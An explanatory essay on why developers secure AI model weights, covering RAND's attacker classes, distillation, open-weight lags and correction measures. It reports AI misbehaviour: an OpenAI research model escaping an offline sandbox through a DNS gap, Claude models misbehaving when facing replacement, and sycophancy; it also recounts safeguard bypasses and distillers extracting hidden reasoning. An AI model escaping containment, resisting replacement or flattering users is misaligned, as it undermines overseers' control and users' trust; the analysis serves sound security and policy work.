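# How securing AI model weights limits misuse and preserves developer control

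## What are model weights, and what does it mean to secure them?

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's consent or knowledge. Securing the weights means preventing anyone from copying, altering or running them without authorisation. Companies have always had a commercial reason to do this. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, adds that the risks from future models may become serious enough to affect national security, in which case a theft would concern many more people than the owner.

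### How a costly model becomes a small file

The models behind today's chatbots and AI agents are neural networks, which pass information through many layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network huge quantities of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, specialised labour and computing power.

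That money pays for finding the right numbers, which cost very little to store. The developer can run the trained model without the training data, and the file's size depends only on the number of weights and how many bits each one takes up. *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (developers usually call them parameters) in a four-bit format. Four bits are half a byte, so the file should be about 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the actual size as 1.56 terabytes. A rival Chinese model with 1.7 trillion parameters takes up 893 gigabytes, according to Willison's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, and either model would fit on a consumer portable drive.

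A file of weights does nothing by itself. To run it, a person also needs:

- **The architecture**, meaning the plan of the network into which the numbers fit. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and 896 sub-networks called experts. Only 16 of the experts process any given fragment of text, so about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights are active at each step.
- **Serving software**, usually called an inference engine, which loads the weights onto the chips and handles incoming requests. Moonshot AI recommends particular engines for Kimi K3.
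- **Chips** with enough memory and speed. Dell lists one of its own servers, built around Nvidia's B300 chips, as a compatible machine.

None of this would delay a well-funded thief for long. RAND listed only computing power and the architecture as prerequisites for abusing a stolen model, and added that a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. Running a model also costs far less than training one. RAND's figures, now old, are a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and less than half a cent for a model to process a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND study, compares a stolen weight file with a stolen training technique. The weight file gives its holder a working capability at once, while the technique may improve several generations of models,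 but only for someone who has the chips, data and engineers to train them.

RAND also focused on weights because they are easier to protect than a model's architecture or training data. An engineer can memorise an architecture, many employees need to know it, and much training data comes from public sources. Weights are bulky, which makes a large unauthorised copy easier to notice or prevent. Few tasks require anyone to read the whole file, so most staff and all ordinary customers can work through an interface that returns the model's outputs but never the weights.

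### Hosted models and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls or contracts for. Users send requests through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model, and they receive only the output. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues describe a finer scale of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through apps and APIs, to releases that include the training code and data with no restrictions on use. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning through an API does not give the customer a copy of the weights, which matters for security because anyone who downloads the weights can make more copies.

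"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private, and some attach licence conditions.

The weights of a hosted model can be in several places. RAND considered five environments where a developer has to protect them: training, research, internal use, the public API, and installations where a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. Holding "the only copies" of a model therefore means controlling all of these environments, including any machine in a customer's building.

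A developer can sell access to a model through its own API and also publish the weights, as Moonshot AI does with Kimi K3. For a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company opened the API first and promised to release the weights by 4 November 2026 (Willison, 2026). A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time, but it cannot reverse that decision because it cannot delete other people's copies. The NTIA, a US government agency that studied open weights, observed that publication also makes use and misuse harder to monitor than access through an API or a web page does.

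### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

Developers try to make models refuse dangerous requests and behave as intended, and some of the safeguards they use are part of the weights. A developer can filter hazardous material, such as certain virology papers, out of the training data so that the model never learns it. After the main training, the developer can fine-tune the model on human feedback, rewarding answers that people rate as helpful and harmless. This teaches the model to decline requests such as those for bomb-making instructions. In adversarial training, staff create tricks that defeat those refusals and train the model to resist them.

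The other safeguards are part of the service built around the weights. Classifiers, usually smaller models, screen the user's input before the main model answers and the answer before the user sees it. Monitoring systems look for suspicious patterns across many requests, and the developer can close the accounts of people who appear to be planning harm. Bengio and colleagues judged such filters very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they require extra computing power and some attacks still get through.

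Moonshot AI recorded both kinds of safeguard when it compared Kimi K3 with American hosted models on 80 in-house programming tasks, some of which touched on cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and triggered a "fallback" on 13 others, which appears to mean that the service passed the work to a different model. Ten tasks set off a "cyber guard" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the older GPT-5.5 refused three. A refusal can come from the weights or from a filter, so the counts do not show exactly how often each safeguard acted. A fallback, however, requires a service that can reroute requests, and someone who runs a downloaded model has no such service unless they build one. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, states that "whoever owns those weights sets usage policies".

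A thief who copies a hosted model's weights does not get the safeguards that run separately on the developer's servers. The copy does include the refusals trained into the weights, but the thief can remove them by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. Knowledge the model never learned is harder to add. Bengio and colleagues cited evidence that filtering the training data can be ten times more effective against this kind of retraining than defences that developers add afterwards, though filtering may also remove knowledge with good uses.

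### Two dangers and one proposed remedy

Misuse is harm caused by people who use a model for malicious ends. For example, a criminal gang might have a model search a company's software for security holes and then write code to exploit them. Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. This can happen without a malicious user. Sycophancy is a mild and well-documented form. Developers fine-tune models to give answers that human raters like, and because raters tend to like agreement, the models learn to flatter. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku, and the model praises it without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables. The same mechanism could do more damage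 in a model that reports on the safety of a bridge or the quality of its own work.

These dangers call for different powers. Against misuse, a developer needs to keep a capability away from certain people. Against misalignment, it needs to be able to change the model or take it out of service. The argument for weight security is that one condition, holding the only copies, supplies both:

1. It denies dangerous capabilities to malicious users, who can reach the model only through a service that filters requests, watches for abuse and can shut them out.
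2. It preserves developer control, meaning the developer's practical ability to monitor, patch, retrain, withdraw or retire every running copy.

Bengio and colleagues wrote that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, except that the stolen model might be among the most capable in existence and the thief would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain a company. On control, they pointed out that the host of a closed model can deliver a fix to all users at once, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install an update.

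Securing weights can preserve a developer's control over its model even when it does little to limit misuse. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model, a malicious user no longer needs the guarded one, but the developer can still patch or withdraw every copy of its own. The theft of even one copy weakens both the developer's control and the limits on misuse.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

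How well a developer can protect its copies of the weights depends on who is trying to steal them. Most discussion of this uses terms from RAND's 2024 report, whose purpose was to give companies and policymakers a common way to talk about how well security measures work in practice.

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were government security specialists, security professionals from industry, independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. The team compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories, from the interviews and published literature. They range from routine attacks, such as exploiting unpatched software, to bribery, planted job candidates, tampered equipment from suppliers and armed break-ins. The team included most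 of the attacks because it found real cases of their use. It included a few on expert testimony alone, because the technique was new or the evidence was not public.

The experts then rated how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5). RAND defined five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system at each level should withstand.

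| Attacker class | Typical attackers | Scale of one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely thwart most of these efforts |
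| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | SL3 can likely thwart these attackers |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 can likely thwart most of these operations |
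| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | The most capable states, on the few targets they want most | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of these operations |

The wording is weaker at the top of the scale, where "could plausibly be claimed to" replaces "can likely". The step from SL4 to SL5 is also larger than a one-level difference implies. RAND estimated that the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer at SL4 should therefore withstand most routine state espionage, but may still lose its weights to a government that has made stealing them a national priority.

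RAND listed concrete measures for each level, placing each measure at the lowest level where the matching attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it guards against. These lists are starting points, not a compliance standard, and RAND did not decide which models need which level. The levels also rest more on judgement than measurement, since RAND describes the feasibility scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. The interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, so the scale is most reliable for the least capable attackers, who worry governments least. The interviewees disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

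Others have nevertheless adopted the vocabulary of RAND's report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels to the protection of training techniques. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements, takes its name from the report. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker assumed that most of the audience had read the report.

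RAND's report covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights. Mimicry includes distillation, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities without copying the file. The report leaves out sabotage of the weights, abuse of a developer's legitimate API, and plans for limiting the harm after a theft. It also excludes models that a developer has already published, because guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download achieves nothing. Because API abuse is out of scope, a developer could reach SL5 and still have a customer who gets past the model's safeguards through an ordinary paid account.

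## How much misuse does keeping the weights secret prevent?

Someone who wants a model to write working code for breaking into a computer system could trick the hosted version through a paid account or steal the weights. A customer has to get past the filters with every request, and the developer may notice and close the account. A thief can run the copied model without either obstacle. Weight security prevents the extra misuse this allows, and the amount depends on how easily people can get the same capability without stealing anything.

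### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. Only the refusals trained into the weights remain, and a thief can often reverse those easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute's testers had little need to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. It occasionally refused hacking tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code), but answered after the testers resubmitted them a few times. On a hosted service, repeated attempts could alert the developer's monitoring system. The developer can't see attempts made on a thief's own machines, and RAND concluded that abusing stolen weights "without restrictions or monitoring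 is eminently feasible".

Someone who steals the weights still has to pay to run the model, but not to create it. At RAND's 2024 prices, the money reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of use. Those prices are out of date, but the ratio of training cost to usage cost is still instructive.

An individual attack might cost little at more recent prices. UK AISI had models attempt simulated break-ins, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A full attempt cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are advertised API prices, and a thief running a stolen model on a small scale would probably use the chips less efficiently. Even so, $1 million, RAND's ceiling for one operation by a criminal syndicate, would buy more than 11,000 attempts at $85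 each.

### Theft and the product are two routes to the same capability

A malicious person can steal a model's weights or misuse the product that the developer sells. A developer that wants to deny such people a capability has to close both routes, because an attacker who can choose freely will take the easier one. Suppose that stealing the weights takes a year, while finding a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the product's safeguards, takes a week. Making the theft twice as hard would still leave the attacker with only a week's work. Even excellent safeguards achieve little if the weights are easy to copy.

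The formula assumes that jailbreaking a model and stealing its weights give an attacker the same thing, and that every attacker can do either. In practice, an amateur can try to jailbreak a chatbot but can't break into a developer's network. Better weight security limits what amateurs can do only if it stops someone more skilled from stealing the weights and publishing them. An intelligence agency could use either method, but a jailbreak may stop working at any time, and the developer can see the agency's prompts. The agency may therefore still find the weights worth stealing even when the product's safeguards are easy to bypass.

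Some people misuse models through the developer's own product, without access to the weights. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April that leading American companies monitor for misuse "with mixed success", and that they must balance prevention against easy access for customers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in September, contains case studies of people who abused its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's analysts were less worried about automated discovery of security holes than about the help that AI gives at every stage of an attack, which lets attackers hit more targets faster and with fewer resources.

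A much larger gap opened on the platforms where contractors chat with Anthropic's models and rate their answers for training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, citing a Risk Report that Anthropic published in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic because a setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

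When Anthropic discovered the problem, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message the contractors had sent. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap probably did no harm, though the search relied on one model's judgement of 133 million exchanges. During those eleven months, perfect weight security would not have stopped a would-be bioweapon maker who took a contracting job.

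### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Outsiders also gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had tried to restrict to a small group. Members of a private online forum were using it on the same day in April 2026 that Anthropic announced its limited testing release. Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April. According to SiliconANGLE's (2026) account of that story, the group used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Fortune (2026) added that the group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group used Mythos Preview regularly, but reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said that it was investigating and, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's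 restricted Mythos AI model*, that it had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems.

The August Risk Report describes a similar case. Following up an outside tip in April, Anthropic found that some people working for its data-labelling vendors had used a security flaw to get an API key, the code that identifies an authorised user. They used it to run models outside their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

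These are probably two accounts of one event. Both involve Mythos Preview, a vendor and the month of April, and the time between the model's announcement and Bloomberg's story fits the two weeks in the Risk Report. But the press described a forum group that used a contractor's credentials and a lucky guess, while Anthropic described contractors who exploited a flaw to get a key. The Next Web's account of the Risk Report also doesn't mention the forum, so two separate breaches remain possible.

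On either reading, unauthorised people used the model without taking its weights. Keeping the weights did shorten the breach, because Anthropic could shut the intruders out the day it learned of them. It could not have done so if they had copied the weights.

### Copying abilities without copying the file

Distillation lets someone with access to a product make a lasting copy of some of the underlying model's abilities. Keeping the weights secret does not prevent this, because distillation requires only the model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model. They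 then used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

American officials say that Chinese companies now do this on a far larger scale. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six of them of "industrial-scale" distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot AI had used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely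 a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

The companies allegedly relied on fraud rather than breaking in. They opened many accounts with similar payment details and bought access from grey-market resellers known as transfer stations, which hide where a request comes from. Developers often conceal a model's step-by-step reasoning because it makes especially good training material. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the distillers got round this by asking a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. MiniMax reportedly redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release by Anthropic.

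The Chinese government rejected the charges. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, noted that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry called the charges unfounded accusations and smears. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

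The commerce ministry argued mainly that distillation is normal, and there is support for that claim. The American agencies described distillation as a legitimate research technique. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, cites Elon Musk's courtroom testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. The agencies object to the scale, the false accounts and the breach of the providers' terms. They have weaker evidence about the Chinese state's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld pointed out that they offered no direct evidence of state direction.

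How much ability distillation can transfer matters more for preventing misuse than the legal dispute does. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer, so the technical arguments deserve more weight.

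Those arguments suggest that distillation helps a lot in some areas but cannot replace the rest of the work of building a model. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils, wrote in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly serves as a starting point, and that the largest gains come from a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. That stage needs the developer's own chips and expertise. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, found that the benefits vary and are very large in areas where a company has not yet built its own training process. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China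 of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

A distilled model can be dangerous even if it is less capable than its teacher. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that malicious actors could replicate a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. If the distiller then publishes the new model's weights, anyone can download capabilities that were once behind an American company's filters.

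Providers can resist distillation by limiting how fast customers can send requests and by looking for groups of accounts that behave alike. The agencies also recommended giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. If a provider wrongly suspected an honest customer, that customer would be paying for worse answers and couldn't find out why.

### Know-how that fits in a conversation

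A rival can also match a model by learning how its developer trained it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such techniques algorithmic insights and identified 44 ways to steal them, compared with the 38 that RAND's earlier team listed for weights. Stealing weights requires moving a file of about a terabyte, while a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal a technique.

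Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. They set out five insight security levels, matched to RAND's five classes of attacker. The two lowest mostly extend ordinary corporate practice. At the two highest, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on travel and remote work. Some of these measures could take years and government help to arrange. They would also slow the company's own research, which depends on people talking to one another. A developer could therefore guard its weights very well and still lose much of its lead through its staff. But someone who steals a technique still has to train a model, so this kind of loss helps well-funded rivals and doesn't directly help a criminal gang.

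### How far behind open-weight models are

The easiest way around weight security is to download a model whose weights are public. How much a malicious user loses by doing so depends on the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that gap with an index that combines many tests of general ability. Its *Open-weight models* also reports a separate index for cyber capabilities. Lyptus Research rates models by how long a human would need to do the hacking tasks the models can complete (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compares results on 17 public and private general benchmarks.

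| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for models released between January and September 2025 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of hacking tasks | About 5.7 months |
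| *How far behind are open models* | 17 general benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

UK AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The testers also used a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this network as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The network had no active defenders. The testers treated this comparison as weaker evidence because they had few such networks.

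TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Kimi K3 went further soon afterwards, completing "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts after evaluators gave it a foothold in the network. The British institute ran that assessment with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and CAISI (2026) still placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation may explain the shortfall. Distillation would produce this pattern if the hosted model refused to write attack code, since its outputs would then contain no examples to train on, but less training on hacking in general would produce it too.

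The figures in the table may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, and the longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some do. All the comparisons also use closed models that outsiders could test, but a thief inside a developer's network might steal a stronger one. In its August Risk Report, for example, Anthropic disclosed an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it had no plans to release.

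A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. Being six months behind matters much more just after a large jump in capability than during a period of slow progress. UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began in 2023 in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautioned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

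### What a delay of a few months is worth

If a closed model gains a dangerous ability and open-weight models match it N months later, keeping the closed model's weights secret can keep the ability from malicious users for at most N months. Leaks through the product can shorten that time. If a thief takes the weights after T months, the ability becomes available to malicious users N − T months sooner than it would have through open-weight models. With a six-month lag, that is five months sooner for a theft after one month, but only one month sooner for a theft after five months.

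Defenders need to use that time to prepare. If they get access to the new model A months after it acquires the ability and need D more months to prepare, they finish in time only if A + D is at most N. A company that spends two months deciding which defenders to trust has used up a third of a six-month lead.

The delay helps most clearly in software security. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix holes in their own systems before attackers have models as good. UK AISI calls the gap "preparation time" for this reason.

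However, a repair protects people only once it reaches their machines, and publishing it can show attackers where the hole was. Epoch AI tested this with Firefox in October 2026. GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model from Z.ai, turned security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks. It did this for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 per release, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. The D in the sum therefore has to include the time until users install the update, and some organisations are very slow to do this. Papadatos, a critic of open release, contrasted ransomware crews that change tactics in a week with hospitals that cannot, in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In the same article, the head of the AI platform Hugging Face argued that open models also help defenders, and the company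 had used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during a breach.

Biology is less favourable to defenders. UK AISI's figures cover only hacking, so N could be quite different for biological weapons. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which is longer than any lag in the table. Vaccine developers also need to know which pathogen to target, and they could not learn which one an attacker will choose from a warning that AI models can help to design pathogens. A few months would be more useful for measures that work against many diseases, such as stockpiling masks or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The extra months would also help against a disease that already has a vaccine, since manufacturers could produce more doses.

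Defenders can do little to prepare for some other kinds of misuse during the delay that secrecy provides. Toner's testimony lists scams and the generation of child sexual abuse material among the common abuses of AI. Software updates can't stop people from believing a persuasive lie. Secrecy can still postpone the extra harm that a better model would do, which spares some people, but society may be no better prepared when the delay ends. Criminals also have no reason to wait for a stolen model if published ones already work well enough for their purposes.

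### Whether theft still adds much

The argument that theft now adds little is that other developers quickly catch up on their own. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert wrote that the simplest explanation for how such a small model could match the leading public American ones is Z.ai's skill. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that permanently cutting off distillation would be a temporary setback for some Chinese companies, because not all of them need it. On this view, stealing weights saves a few months at most, and a malicious user who cannot wait can look for a gap in the product's safeguards.

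People who worry about the frontier gap reply that the most dangerous abilities fall within those months. When GLM-5.2 came out, CAISI judged it probably the best open-weight model for hacking, yet significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI also found a longer lag in cyber capabilities than in general ability, although it measured the two several months apart. The evidence therefore favours the view that theft still matters for hacking but adds little to scams and other abuses that don't need a frontier model.

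The harm from a theft also depends on what the thief does with the weights. An activist or a criminal gang might publish them, which would give everyone the capability at once but would also alert defenders. A state could keep its copy secret and use it against selected targets. Fewer people would have the model, but the victims might still believe they had months left to prepare.

Guarding a model's weights prevents less misuse as open-weight models catch up with the model. To prevent misuse, a developer should therefore guard its newest models most closely, including those it has not released. A developer that still guards an old model after open-weight models have caught up does so mainly to keep control of its own copies.

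## What can a developer do with a model only while it holds every copy?

A developer may need to repair or withdraw a model even if criminals have no interest in stealing it. The developer can do this for every user at once only while it runs every copy.

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) made an early case that a developer should prepare to restrict a model after release, with a team in charge and agreed thresholds for acting. They argued that testing before release would miss some dangers, and that others would appear only later, when users found ways to get more out of a model. Their proposals, which borrowed from the way companies respond to cyberattacks, left out open-weight models because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" there.

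### Ways to correct a hosted model

The main corrective actions change different parts of a service. The speeds below are rough and are measured from when the developer decides to act.

| Action | What the developer changes | Approximate speed |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a job | Whether one particular run of the model may continue | Seconds to hours |
| Cutting off a user | Who may send requests | Minutes |
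| Updating the system prompt | The standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation | Hours |
| Updating a classifier | The filter that screens requests or answers | Hours to days |
| Rolling back | Which saved version of the weights answers requests | About a day |
| Withdrawing the model | Whether anyone outside the company can use it | Hours |
| Retraining | The weights themselves | Days to months |
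| Retiring the model | Whether the company goes on offering it at all | Usually months, with notice to customers |

A developer's quickest responses to misuse don't change the weights. A new classifier can block a jailbreak that people are using, and engineers may need very few examples to train it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write many variations on a single example of each jailbreak, then trained an input filter on them, which left the model behind the filter as vulnerable as before. The best method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, but by only about 15 for attacks that differed more from the examples.

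Retraining can correct the flaw itself. It takes longer because the developer must produce new weights and check that the change has not damaged something else. It may also be incomplete. O'Brien and colleagues noted that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them.

Cutting off a user works best when the developer knows who the user is. Many people reach a model through another company's app, and the developer may see only the app's account. Closing that account would cut off every customer of the app. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also listed milder measures, such as capping the number of prompts per hour or stopping the model from browsing the web and using other software. They also suggested letting approved customers, such as emergency services, keep their access while everyone else lost it.

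OpenAI used two of the actions in April 2025 to correct GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. An update on 25 April had made the model so sycophantic that it endorsed users' anger and impulsive plans. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI published this timeline in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The flawed update was in use for about four days, and users did not have to install anything for OpenAI to remove it.

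### Withdrawing and retiring a model

Companies have sometimes withdrawn a model completely. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay 16 hours after launch in 2016 because it was posting abuse, and Meta took down Galactica, a scientific writing model that invented facts, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that neither was available long enough to become part of other companies' products. They worried that a company would hesitate much longer to withdraw a model that many businesses depended on.

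A much larger withdrawal followed on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). It restored them on 1 July, according to a later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

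The two sides disagreed about whether the withdrawal was necessary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a jailbreak of Fable 5 could make a cyber weapon work, and accused Anthropic of refusing either to fix it or to pull the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Whoever was right, the order took effect the same day and was reversed 19 days later. Both were possible because the weights had stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. If foreign customers had held copies, Anthropic could have asked them to stop using the model but could not have forced them to.

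The legal basis for the order was less clear than the technical one. Export controls apply most naturally to weights, as Rozenshtein observed, but ordinary users of a hosted model never receive its weights. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law because it restricted merely using a model.

Retirement is a planned withdrawal with no intention of restoring the service, so the developer has to decide what to do with the weights file. For a dangerous model, O'Brien and colleagues listed destroying the model's data, or even the physical equipment, as one option. For ordinary retirements, Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company existed. Its reasons included research on past models, some users' attachment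 to them, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also noted that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

Preserving a retired model lets a developer investigate a flaw discovered later, but it also leaves a file that someone could steal. Anthropic's promise to preserve old weights therefore commits it to guarding them, perhaps for decades, even though an old model is of little use to most thieves.

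### Stopping a model during development

Developers also need to correct models that no customer has used. On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI was working on a question in an environment that was supposed to be offline. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

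That was far slower than OpenAI had planned. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the procedures OpenAI announced in August required an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they had to pause the run at once. The alert on 20 September came well within its deadline, but the run stopped about two hours late.

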